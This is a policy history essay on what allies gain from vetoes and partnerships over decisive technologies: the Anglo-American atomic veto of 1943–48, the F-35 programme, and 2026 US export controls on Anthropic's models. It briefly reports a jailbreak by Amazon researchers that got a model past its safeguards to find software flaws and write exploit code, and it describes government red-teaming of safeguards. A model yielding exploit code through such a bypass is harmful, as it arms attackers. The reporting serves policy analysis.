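In August 1943 Britain obtained the right to stop the United States from using the atomic bomb. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed a secret agreement in Quebec that neither country would use the weapon against anyone else without the other's consent. This is probably the closest precedent for giving an ally a say over how the lead state uses a decisive technology. The United States kept to the agreement during the war, then spent two years trying to replace it, and Britain gave up its veto in January 1948.

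### What Britain brought

Britain started ahead of the United States in work on the bomb. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes how two émigré physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out in spring 1940 that a moderate amount of highly enriched uranium would make an extremely efficient explosive. In July 1941 the Maud Committee, a group of senior British scientists, set out the steps for building a bomb. By September Churchill had accepted the committee's advice, which made Britain the first country to decide to acquire one. Roosevelt's chief science advisers were still asking whether the work should continue.

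Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British were unenthusiastic because they thought they were ahead in the science. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had also warned him that whoever owned an enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Cherwell did not want Britain at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour.

A year later Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant, while the Americans had begun the huge Manhattan Project. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British work, called Britain's early research "a dwindling asset", and the Americans had become reluctant to let British scientists join them. Britain therefore negotiated from a weakening position, but it could still offer scientists who might help finish the bomb sooner, which mattered a good deal in wartime.

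Britain also helped obtain uranium, though mostly after the agreement. In June 1944 the two governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy ore around the world, above all from the Belgian Congo. The United States paid half the cost.

### The terms

In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943, text at Atomic Archive), Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other. Each also needed the other's consent to use it against a third party or to tell a third party about it.

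Roosevelt and Churchill also set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. The committee was to agree on the programme of work in both countries, allocate scarce materials and settle questions about what the agreement meant. They gave it no voting rule and no chair who could break a deadlock. Canada had a seat on the committee but no veto over use of the bomb.

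Britain's right to information depended on the subject. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could see everything, and scientists working on the same part of the research could exchange ideas. Information about designing and operating large plants would be shared only under special arrangements, which the committee would approve if they would bring the bomb sooner. Britain therefore had the weakest right to the information it would most need to build its own bomb after the war.

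In return, Churchill gave up any claim to post-war industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the US President considered "fair and just", on the grounds that the United States was bearing most of the cost of production. Britain had a veto over the weapon but almost no guaranteed share of anything else the project might produce. On the space station, by contrast, US allies have firm shares of use but a weak say in decisions.

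The agreement had no end date and did not specify whether the veto would outlast the war. Roosevelt and Churchill partly addressed this at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, in September 1944, when they agreed that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both countries decided to end it. But Brown writes that Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about this second agreement, and it became a dead letter.

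### The consent of July 1945

Britain used its right once, to approve the use of the bomb. Hymans (2009) reconstructs the decision in *Britain and Hiroshima*. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Wilson, a British member of the committee, told London that the Americans would soon need an answer. Anderson asked for Churchill's views on 2 May and waited almost three weeks for a short reply. He drafted instructions for Wilson the day it arrived, and Churchill took another four weeks to return them with minor changes. Churchill initialled the final request on 1 July.

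Three days later, at the Pentagon, Wilson told the committee that his government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan. The minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945) record only that the members "took note" of the two governments' agreement. Britain gave its consent 12 days before the first atomic bomb test, and set no conditions on targets, timing, warning or the number of bombs.

Very few people in London could have objected, because Churchill refused to brief the Cabinet, the ministers for the armed services or the chiefs of staff on the project. On one of Anderson's requests to do so, he wrote, "What can they do about it?" Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister in late July, later said that he had known nothing about the bomb.

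The few who did know had doubts. From March 1944 Anderson urged Churchill to consider international control of atomic energy, and to approach the Soviet Union about it, before the Allies used the weapon. Anderson and his colleagues also arranged for the physicist Niels Bohr to argue for this in person. Bohr said that Churchill scolded him and Cherwell like schoolboys, and that Roosevelt seemed more sympathetic. At Hyde Park the two leaders rejected the idea. In 1945 Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went on his own initiative to the US Secretary of War to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Cherwell thought it was too late for Britain to intervene in the American debate, but he expected the Americans to propose some form of control themselves before using the bomb, which they did not do.

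Historians disagree about why Churchill consented so easily. Britain's official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, thought the British government knew its opinion would make no difference and hoped to win cooperation after the war by raising no difficulties. Others, including Martin Sherwin, think Churchill wanted the bomb as a way to pressure the Soviet Union. Hymans argues that Churchill hadn't grasped how much the bomb would change. On this account, he understood only when he read the full report of the test on 22 July, after Britain had consented.

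Churchill may have replied slowly for the reason Hymans gives, or because he thought the matter was settled, since he and Roosevelt had already considered using the bomb on Japan when they met at Hyde Park. Hymans concedes that there is little solid evidence of Churchill's motives before late July.

Nobody can know what would have happened if Britain had refused. Hymans finds it hard to imagine a British veto stopping a determined American government. He gives more weight to the opportunity Anderson's group missed in 1944, when American thinking was still unsettled and Britain had more leverage. The veto did oblige American officials to ask for British consent, and they did so more than three months before Hiroshima, early enough for a serious discussion if Churchill had wanted one.

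An ally with a veto over the deployment of an AGI system could waste that veto in the same way. If only the prime minister and a few advisers knew about the system, they might approve its use before they had seen the important test results. They might also give general approval for its use against a named adversary, and so give up any say in how the lead state used it.

### From consent to consultation

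Attlee went to Washington in November 1945 to arrange how the partnership would continue in peacetime. On 16 November he, President Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Anderson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, drafted a paper on what should replace the Quebec Agreement. Brown writes that the new arrangement would have kept a duty to consult before using the bomb. Britain could have argued against an attack, but the United States could have gone ahead anyway.

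In exchange, Britain would have gained more freedom to use atomic energy commercially. The US Secretary of War told the Combined Policy Committee in December that the new document would replace the whole Quebec Agreement, including the clause on commercial uses. According to Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Truman and Attlee were to exchange letters declaring that Britain could develop atomic energy for industry without restriction.

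The talks then failed for reasons that had little to do with the veto. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans did not want to help with them in a country so exposed to attack. They also pointed out that the United Nations Charter might require them to register a new agreement, which could make it public. In April 1946 the British suggested recording the terms in the committee's minutes instead. The Americans, with Canadian support, replied that they would have to report that too.

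Attlee protested to Truman in a message printed in Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*. He said he was surprised that Washington would neither sign a new agreement nor continue under the old ones. He argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and was entitled to American help in restarting them. Truman answered that "full and effective cooperation" meant basic science, and that nobody had told him it included designs for plants. Attlee asked King to support the British reading. King declined, according to a note by Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, in the files of the State Department (1946).

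Because the governments had not reached a new agreement, the veto formally remained in force. The deadlock over information also continued, but it hurt only Britain, because the United States could withhold its plant designs simply by failing to agree.

### Congress finds out

In August 1946 Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act*, which made it a crime to pass on a broad range of atomic information, with death as the maximum penalty. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had helped turn Congress against sharing. Members of Congress did not know that Roosevelt had promised Britain an exchange of information, or that Britain had a veto. They learned of the Quebec Agreement only in 1947 (International Churchill Society, 2013).

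The same law led to the disclosure by requiring the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission to keep a committee of Congress informed. Officials had to reveal that the United States needed British consent to use its main weapon, and that Britain was receiving half of the uranium from the Congo while American bomb-makers were short of it.

Two leading Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, wanted the veto removed. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal described a meeting with them in November 1947. He wrote that the diplomat Robert Lovett said Britain had wanted the veto partly because it feared reprisals if the United States used the bomb in Europe. Lovett said the US government aimed, among other things, to end the veto and move most of Britain's uranium to the United States. Vandenberg was satisfied, but said he would propose conditions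 on long-term American aid to Britain if talks with Britain failed.

### What Britain gave up in 1948

The three governments reached a new arrangement on 7 January 1948 and called it a *modus vivendi*, meaning a provisional way of working together. It declared their earlier atomic agreements "null and of no effect", with exceptions that did not include the veto, according to the State Department's *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952).

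| Subject | Earlier arrangement | From January 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the bomb | Each country needed the other's consent | Britain had no right to refuse |
| New uranium from the Congo | Half to Britain under the 1946 split | All to the United States for two years |
| Uranium held in Britain | About 3,200 tons | Britain kept what it needed for current operations, and the United States could use the rest |
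| Technical information | The Quebec terms, which had largely stopped working | Exchange in nine areas, as far as national laws allowed |
| Combined Policy Committee | Agreed the programme of work and allocated materials | Allocated ore and discussed common problems |

The arrangement was a minute of the Combined Policy Committee, the method that the Americans had rejected when Britain proposed it in 1946. In his report to Congress, *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), Lovett noted as an advantage that it did not need the Senate's approval. The legal objection evidently mattered less once Washington wanted a deal.

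Lovett also told Congress that the exchange of information was "heavily loaded in our favor". The United States would share information only if doing so promoted its national security. Lovett had a reason to make the outcome sound good to the people who had demanded it, but Arneson also found, some years later, that the United States had been more restrictive than Britain would have liked. By then the United States had consistently received most of the available ore.

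### Half of the uranium

Britain's share of the uranium proved no more secure than its veto. On 4 July 1945, at the meeting that recorded Britain's consent to the bombing, the Combined Policy Committee assigned all the jointly bought ore to the United States for as long as the war lasted. The British members recalled this decision in a 1946 paper, the committee's *Memorandum on Allocation*, and asked for an even split between the United States on one side and Britain and Canada on the other, to match what each side paid.

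In July 1946 Britain got half of all new ore, under an interim arrangement that left the governments free to choose a different basis for later years. Britain then accumulated far more uranium than it could use while the American programme ran short, so the Americans could argue that the split was wasteful as well as inconvenient.

A permanent agreement might have lasted longer. Still, the British negotiators arrived in late 1947 with Cabinet instructions not to ship any of the uranium stockpile, and they gave up most of it. According to Lovett, the Americans persuaded them that no Western country would be safe if a uranium shortage held back American bomb production. An ally with a fixed share of an AGI project's chips could face the same argument if its own projects left some of those chips idle while the lead state was racing China.

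### Why Britain could not keep the veto

Because the agreement was secret, Roosevelt could promise Britain a veto without asking Congress. A treaty would have needed two-thirds of the Senate. Congress would quite possibly have refused, so Britain may never have had the option of a secure veto. But secrecy also made the veto hard to defend. With no treaty or law behind it, the veto depended on presidents and officials wanting to keep it, and by late 1945 both leaders who had signed the agreement were out of office.

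Britain also could not defend the veto in public. In December 1950, a minister told Parliament that no formal agreement governed atomic cooperation with the United States and Canada (Hansard (1950)). Even in 1954, when a member asked why Attlee's government had surrendered the veto, Attlee denied that it had (Hansard (1954)).

Such promises usually weaken because the ally's help is no longer needed, but that was only partly true of Britain. By the end of the war, the United States had working plants and tested weapons, so it needed British scientists much less. But it needed uranium more than before, and Britain held thousands of tons of it and had a claim to half of the new supply. In 1947 Britain had more physical leverage than most of the allies in the other cases, but it still lost both the veto and the ore.

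Britain probably gave up its veto because refusing would have put American support outside atomic policy at risk. Its economy was in serious trouble, it hoped for American aid under the Marshall Plan, and it relied on the United States for protection against the Soviet Union. Forrestal recorded Vandenberg's threat as a remark among Americans, so British negotiators may never have heard it, but they would hardly have needed to. An ally in an AGI project could similarly hold an essential component and still give way because it needed American troops or access to American markets.

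Britain may also have thought the veto was worth little by then. In January 1947 it had secretly decided to build its own bomb, for which technical information would be more useful than a promise about American bombs. If so, the exchange was reasonable, but the information was limited and the partnership soon got worse. Early in 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in Britain's atomic programme, confessed to having spied for the Soviet Union, which ended the small remaining chance of a joint programme. Brown dates the first durable nuclear arrangement between the two countries to 1958. By then Britain had its own nuclear weapons, and the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik had made American leaders feel vulnerable.

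### Promises after the veto

Attlee tried to recover at least a right to consultation during the Korean War. Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record*, reports that Truman promised on 7 December 1950 not to consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, Truman said no, because writing down a man's word did not make it any better. The next day his advisers reminded him how hard Congress had fought to end the Quebec veto, and he agreed to replace the promise with two sentences in the public communiqué that did not commit him to consult. American officials then asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own.

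Britain secured more say over the use of American bases on its own territory. American bombers had been stationed there since the Berlin airlift of 1948, and the bases made Britain an obvious target for a Soviet attack, but there was no formula for how the United States could use them. In October 1951 the two governments agreed that use of the bases in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision in the light of the circumstances at the time, and Truman and Churchill confirmed this publicly in January 1952. The agreement covered only the bases, so the United States could still launch an atomic attack from elsewhere without British consent. The two governments could also disagree about what a joint decision required. But Jones (2011), in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*, finds that the Americans saw an overriding need for allied support in a general war, which gave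 British views some power to restrain them.

### How strong the veto was

On paper, Britain's right passed the first test better than most. It bound the United States on the most important decision in the project, with no exception for emergencies and no chair to overrule a refusal. But Britain never refused, so there is no evidence that the right would have held in a real disagreement.

The default also favoured Britain on the use of the bomb, because the Americans could not drop it if Britain said nothing. Britain did not have to assemble a majority or persuade anyone to stop. After the war, however, Britain badly needed new agreements on information and plants, and without them it would get nothing. The United States could therefore offer concessions on information and plants in exchange for an end to the veto on use.

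Britain was weakest on enforcement. No court could have heard its case, and the United States had every bomb and the aircraft to deliver them. Britain could have withheld uranium, but that would have slowed production of later bombs without preventing the use of existing ones.

An ally with a similar veto in an AGI project would also find it harder to detect a breach. The world knew within hours that the United States had used an atomic bomb, so a breach of the Quebec Agreement would have been obvious. But the lead state in an AGI project could use a model for intelligence work or cyberattacks without outsiders noticing. Unless the ally's own staff could see what the system was doing, the ally might never learn that the lead state had ignored its veto.

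## The F-35 fighter: what partners' money and work bought

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. Eight countries joined the United States in developing it: Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Canada. Britain signed first, in 2001, and paid about $2 billion. In return it got staff posts, contracts and early influence, but no veto like the one over the atomic bomb that it had given up more than fifty years earlier.

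### What each level of partnership bought

The development phase had three levels of partnership, and a country's level depended mainly on how much it paid. The table is based on *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The cost shares count only cash.

| Level | Partner | Contribution | Share of cost | Posts in the programme office | Could use the technical data for |
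|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Britain | $2,056m | 6.2% | 10 | Any version of the F-35 |
| II | Italy | $1,028m | 3.1% | 5 | Two of the three versions |
| II | Netherlands | $800m | 2.4% | 3 | One version, and the older F-16 |
| III | Turkey | $175m | 0.5% | 1 | The joint project only |
| III | Australia and Canada | $150m each | 0.3–0.4% each | 1 each | The joint project only |
| III | Denmark and Norway | $125m each | 0.3–0.4% each | 1 each | The joint project only |

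Washington had wanted Britain to pay $2.5 billion, about a tenth of the development cost. Britain didn't have the money, and the estimated cost had grown to $33.1 billion by 2003, so Britain's share came to about a sixteenth.

None of this money paid for aircraft. It gave partners delivery priority over later foreign buyers, based on what each had contributed. Britain, Italy and the Netherlands also did not have to pay a charge that helps the Pentagon recover development costs. The Pentagon set this charge for F-35 sales in the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Nonrecurring Cost (NC) Recoupment Charge* (2010).

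On paper, the partners were well protected against rising development costs. The United States could not increase a partner's contribution without that partner's consent, and by 2003 it had not asked the partners to cover any of the growth in the estimate, which had started at $21.2 billion. But the Pentagon could respond to an overrun by delaying the aircraft or ordering fewer, and the partners would then wait longer or pay more for each one. Britain was planning an aircraft carrier for 2012 around this fighter, so a delay could leave the ship without fighters. GAO also noted that if a partner refused to share a legitimate cost, the United States could retaliate when it negotiated the next phase, and in the worst case exclude that partner.

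Britain had the most influence at the start. Its military needs went into the official requirements, and it took part in the final choice of contractor. Even Canada had direct input into the requirements, according to a Canadian official's 2010 testimony, published by openparliament.ca. The partners' needs were one reason the fighter comes in three versions, but American forces were buying all three too. The allies could shape the design while the Americans were still deciding what they wanted, which is easier than changing a decision the Americans have already made.

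Level III, the cheapest level of partnership, was good value for information. Its partners had no direct vote on requirements, but their staff could see most of the programme documents that British staff could see. Denmark paid $125 million for its one post, while Britain paid about $206 million for each of its ten.

The United States did not guarantee work to any of the partners. Lockheed was supposed to choose F-35 suppliers by competition, regardless of country, whereas ITER's members divided the parts among themselves in advance. Some governments could not win domestic support for joining on those terms, so Lockheed signed side agreements with them about the contracts their firms could bid for. In at least one case, it promised a foreign company specific work.

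### The production memorandum

The three levels ended with the development phase. A second memorandum, which covers production, maintenance and upgrades, took effect at the end of 2006 and runs until 2052, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *The phases of the JSF programme*. Each of the nine countries has one representative on its executive board.

The board has made at least some decisions by unanimous consent. In the JSF Executive Steering Board's *Decision Memorandum # 5* (2008), all nine members agreed to change the years in which the Netherlands and the United States expected to buy their aircraft. Denmark, which planned to buy 48 aircraft, had to sign, as did the United States, which planned to buy 2,443. The change was minor because the numbers were only estimates. When Britain signed the memorandum of understanding, its defence procurement minister, Lord Drayson, said that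 it did not commit the country to buying any aircraft (Defense Industry Daily). The F-35 Joint Program Office, which carries out that memorandum from day to day, also represents the US government.

The rules for joint testing were less equal. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Amendment Number 1 to the JSF IOT&E MOU*, an American chaired the committee that oversaw the tests. The United States had two votes on it and Britain had one, while Italy and the Netherlands sent delegates without votes. If the committee could not decide in time, testing continued under an American director.

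A later agreement, the U.S. Department of Defense's *F-35 IOT&E MOU*, let Britain, the Netherlands and Australia write their own test reports, subject to disclosure laws. An ally worried about an AGI system's safety might gain more from the right to write its own test reports than from having one vote against two.

Countries that bought the F-35 later are customers rather than partners. They have no officials in the programme office, no vote on future development, and a smaller share of the work. Japan asked in June 2019 how it could become a partner, and the Pentagon planned to refuse, according to Defense News' *Japan wants to be an official F-35 partner*. By then Japan intended to own 147 of the aircraft, more than any country except the United States. It wanted a say in upgrades and better access to flight safety information, and hinted that it would pay.

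The official reason for refusing Japan's request to join was that the partnership had closed on 15 July 2002. The Pentagon also feared that other customers, such as South Korea and Israel, would make the same request. A former senior official in the programme pointed out that the Pentagon had made the rules and could change them. An ally that hesitates over an AGI project could end up like Japan, buying more than most of the founding partners but with less say than any of them.

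### The source code

Britain wanted to be able to maintain and modify its own F-35s. Aviation International News' *JSF Partners Craft Technology MOU* (2006) reported that it feared the United States would withhold the stealth and avionics technology this required. Much of the argument was about *source code*, the form in which programmers write and change software. A country without the source code can run the aircraft's software but cannot readily alter it.

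In 2006 Britain and several other partners attacked the American restrictions and threatened to leave the programme (FlightGlobal). Their timing was good because they had not yet signed the production memorandum, and Lockheed could not plan its factories until it knew who would buy aircraft and when, as one of its executives later testified (openparliament.ca).

Tony Blair took the matter to George W. Bush. The two leaders agreed in a joint statement that Britain would have "operational sovereignty", including the ability to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the fighter (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brits Have Their Way, Partly*). Drayson signed the memorandum on 12 December 2006, saying he had received the necessary assurances.

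Three years later the United States announced that it would not release the source code to anyone. A central facility would write the software and send upgrades to every country that flew the aircraft. Moore, Young, Ito and colleagues (2010), researchers at a British defence university, wrote in *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* that this reopened a dispute the two leaders had settled. They warned that other allies would ask what they could expect if Washington treated its closest ally this way.

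The joint statement promised Britain the ability to upgrade the aircraft but did not say how Britain would get it, so Washington could argue that a central facility was enough. This is the problem of incomplete contracts that Hart describes, and the United States got to decide what the statement had left open because it held the code. Britain's defence ministry did not publicly object, saying that it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident of receiving more.

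Britain shares a laboratory with Australia and Canada that can modify the aircraft's mission data and electronic warfare files, according to UK Defence Journal. Most partners did not get this. The laboratory lets Britain change some of the information the aircraft uses, though Britain had asked for the means to change the aircraft itself. An AGI project could offer allies a similar compromise by letting them adapt a model to their own needs while the lead state kept the weights.

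### The second engine and British weapons

The Pentagon originally paid for two competing engines, from Pratt & Whitney and General Electric, and then planned to drop the second. Britain had an industrial interest because Rolls-Royce was a major engine subcontractor. Blair asked Bush to overrule the Pentagon and failed, and the Pentagon eventually cancelled the second engine. Britain's top-level status allowed it to take its objection to the president but gave it no say over how the United States spent its own money.

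Britain has also waited to fit its own weapons. Under the development agreements, a partner had to pay for any feature that only it wanted, including weapons outside the common design. That is fair to the other partners, but a British missile still depends on an American upgrade schedule even if Britain pays the full cost. Sophy Antrobus of King's College London told a House of Lords committee in 2025 that there was little point in an F-35 without a *stand-off weapon*, which a pilot can fire from a safe distance. Forces News' *UK's early F-35 advantage fading as allies outpace on fleet size* reported that she thought it would be "mad" to separate British weapons from the American programme.

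The delays don't necessarily mean that Washington put Britain last. Antrobus said that every F-35 delivered in 2024 was late, by an average of 238 days. She argued that if the US government could not make its own contractor deliver on time, Britain was unlikely to do better.

### Turkey loses its aircraft and its work

Turkey had contributed $175 million to development, planned to buy 100 aircraft and had a seat on the executive board. When Turkey signed the production memorandum, Lockheed Martin's *Turkey Joins F-35 Program's Production and Sustainment Phase* (2007) estimated that Turkish industry could compete for up to $10 billion of work over 30 years.

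In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme because Turkey was acquiring a Russian air defence system. It blocked the sale of the 100 aircraft and also decided to end the work of Turkish companies, although they had helped make hundreds of parts. Defense News reported in July that this work would stop early in 2020 and that production would move first to the United States and then to other partners.

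That timetable suggests the Pentagon thought it could replace a supplier of hundreds of parts in well under a year. The Pentagon may have been too optimistic, since new suppliers need time to learn to make parts for a stealth fighter, and Turkish parts probably stayed in the supply chain longer than planned. But even a long delay would only have postponed Turkey's loss of the work, and it would not have given Turkey its aircraft. Other allies had a reason not to object, because they could expect to pick up some of the contracts.

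Turkey's representative had signed the board's unanimous decision in 2008, but a seat on a board that worked by consent did not protect Turkey when the United States wanted it out. Russia kept its place at ITER after invading Ukraine because the other members had no procedure for expelling it. But in the F-35 programme, the United States could decide whether to deliver the aircraft, and a partner gets little from the programme without them.

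### Britain's position in 2025

By 2025 Britain's early advantage had faded. Antrobus told the Lords committee that the top level of partnership had ended when development did, and that Britain was now equal to the other partners. She still thought its early role had a lasting effect, and that Britain could influence the programme most effectively through the 38 British staff in the programme office, almost four times as many as in 2003.

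Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, linked partners' influence to their orders. Britain once planned to buy 138 aircraft but had ordered 48, with about 40 in service. Australia, which had paid $150 million towards development, had 72 and flew them nearly twice as much. He thought Australia was now competing with Britain to be Washington's preferred partner.

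British industry did better. Antrobus said that Britain makes 15 percent of each F-35, though UK Defence Journal calls the figure heavily disputed. If it is roughly right, Britain's share of the work is more than twice its share of the development cost, and the work has continued after the status ended. This is an impressive return, since Britain had no guarantee of contracts, but there is little evidence that the work has given the British government more control. Britain would lose jobs if it stopped making parts, and Turkey's removal suggests how Washington might respond to a threat to do so.

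### Software and spares

In 2003 several partners told GAO that they needed technical data to set up their own support for the aircraft, but they got a global support system instead. The Netherlands Court of Audit explains that the programme office manages maintenance for everyone, Lockheed and Pratt & Whitney provide it, and each country pays an annual fee. Some of this work takes place in Europe, where the Dutch air base at Woensdrecht maintains engines. The programme office also chose Woensdrecht as the site of the European distribution centre for parts.

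This dependence worried more people in 2025 and 2026, as allies became less sure of American support. Some critics suggested that the United States had a "kill switch" that could disable an ally's aircraft remotely. Nobody has publicly shown that one exists, and Washington would hardly need one, because it controls the source code and its programme office runs the system that supplies upgrades and spares. An ally cut off from upgrades and spares could still fly its aircraft for a while, but it would run short of parts and its software would fall out of date. The Dutch could hold up parts for their neighbours in return, but that would not get them the next software upgrade.

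### How much the partners controlled

The partners' clearest binding right was that the United States could not make them pay more for development. Their access to technology was subject to American disclosure rules, and Britain did not get the aircraft's source code even after a joint statement by the US president and the British prime minister.

The default when partners disagreed usually favoured the United States as well. Testing continued if the dispute was about a test, and the Americans kept the software if it was about software. The exception was purchases, which required a unanimous decision by the board, but the default there was to keep a schedule that did not commit anyone to buy.

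Britain's best means of enforcement was to withhold its signature and its orders. In 2006, when the United States wanted both, this won Britain a promise. By the time Washington interpreted that promise in 2009, Britain had already signed and had no alternative fighter for its new carriers. An ally in an AGI project should therefore get what it is promised, or a precise description of it, before signing. It would also have less time to react than an F-35 partner if the lead state cut it off, because an F-35 keeps flying for a while without American support, whereas access to a model on American servers can end the same day.

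## Allied access to American frontier models in 2026

There is no joint AGI project yet, so allied governments and firms mostly use American models as ordinary customers, for as long as both the developer and the US government allow it. In June 2026, every US ally lost access to an American model within a day, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two most advanced models from foreigners. The public regained access to one of them on 1 July.

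### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme that looks for weaknesses in software before attackers find them.

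Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, so the Commerce Department turned to export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

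| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected organisations |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Selected US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Selected US organisations, with talks under way on foreign ones |

Anthropic disputed the reason for the order, saying that weaker models already on the market, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but allied governments had no procedure for assessing the evidence themselves.

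### What the allies lost

The order made no exception for allies. Many close allies were already relying on Mythos for cyber defence, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been about to join Project Glasswing. It met Anthropic on a Thursday and learned the next day that it would not get access, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*.

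British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that had built Fable into their work also lost access without warning, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

There is no public sign that Washington consulted any ally first, and it left little time to do so. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of the House of Lords said that Anthropic itself had less than 90 minutes to comply. The British minister replied that her government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, later told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, "rather than having something that gets imposed" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

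### How they reacted

Britain spent the following weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. Officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restriction for everyone than for one country, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. They did lift the restriction on Fable for everyone.

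At the G7 summit a few days after the order, representatives of several countries asked the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the best American models. They argued that better tools would help allies defend themselves against China. They did not reach an agreement, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. President Macron of France also discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). But Anthropic could not have given France access without a US licence, even if it had wanted to.

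Other responses aimed to reduce dependence on the United States. Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that the French prime minister announced that the civil service would use a tool based on models from the Paris company Mistral. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the ban showed the danger of relying too much on certain models. Earlier in the year he had proposed that middle powers pool computing resources and use their firms' place in the supply chain to bargain. There is no sign that any middle power threatened to hold back supplies in June.

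### Why the models came back

Allied complaints may have helped, but Anthropic and the US government resolved the dispute between themselves. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to major new models, staff to help with testing, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and a significant amount of computing time for government research. Anthropic said it hoped this could become the beginnings of a template for global coordination, but its specific promises were to the US government. The government ended up with more access than it had before the dispute, while the allies regained part of the access they had lost.

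American customers had lost the models too, because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners, and this probably also helped the allies. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at firms including Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to drop the restrictions. The allies cannot count on Americans losing access next time. SC Media UK reported that Fable returned after nationality checks were introduced, although Anthropic's account does not mention any. If such checks work, a future order could cut off foreigners while Americans kept access. The partial return of Mythos on 26 June already had that effect.

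The Commerce Department can still withdraw access whenever it sees fit, as Axios pointed out after the restrictions ended.

### Thirty days for one government

On 2 June, ten days before it restricted Fable and Mythos, the administration issued an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier version reportedly asked for 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

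In practice, companies now have good reason to do what the government asks. In late June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got approval to launch the model broadly on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the restrictions on Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. The centre often criticises Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached a similar conclusion in June.

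No ally is publicly known to have a role in this process. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, and only the participating companies know the details, according to the AI Now Institute. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If an American company refused to let Britain test a model, British officials might be unable to tell whether the company or Washington had made the decision.

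### What Britain may test

Britain has had better access than most allies through its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The institute works with developers under voluntary agreements.

In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse and versions of its models with some protections removed. The institute could also read the reasoning of the systems that monitor users, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They met about once a week for several months. Around the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the institute's staff submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to fix its products or retrain its filters. Anthropic has also said it improved its safeguards after testing by the British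 and American governments.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Britain had real authority here without formal authority. It had no vote at OpenAI, but its experts knew something the company needed to know, and the company changed its product. Its influence was probably greatest where the two agreed on the aim, since OpenAI also wanted safeguards that worked.

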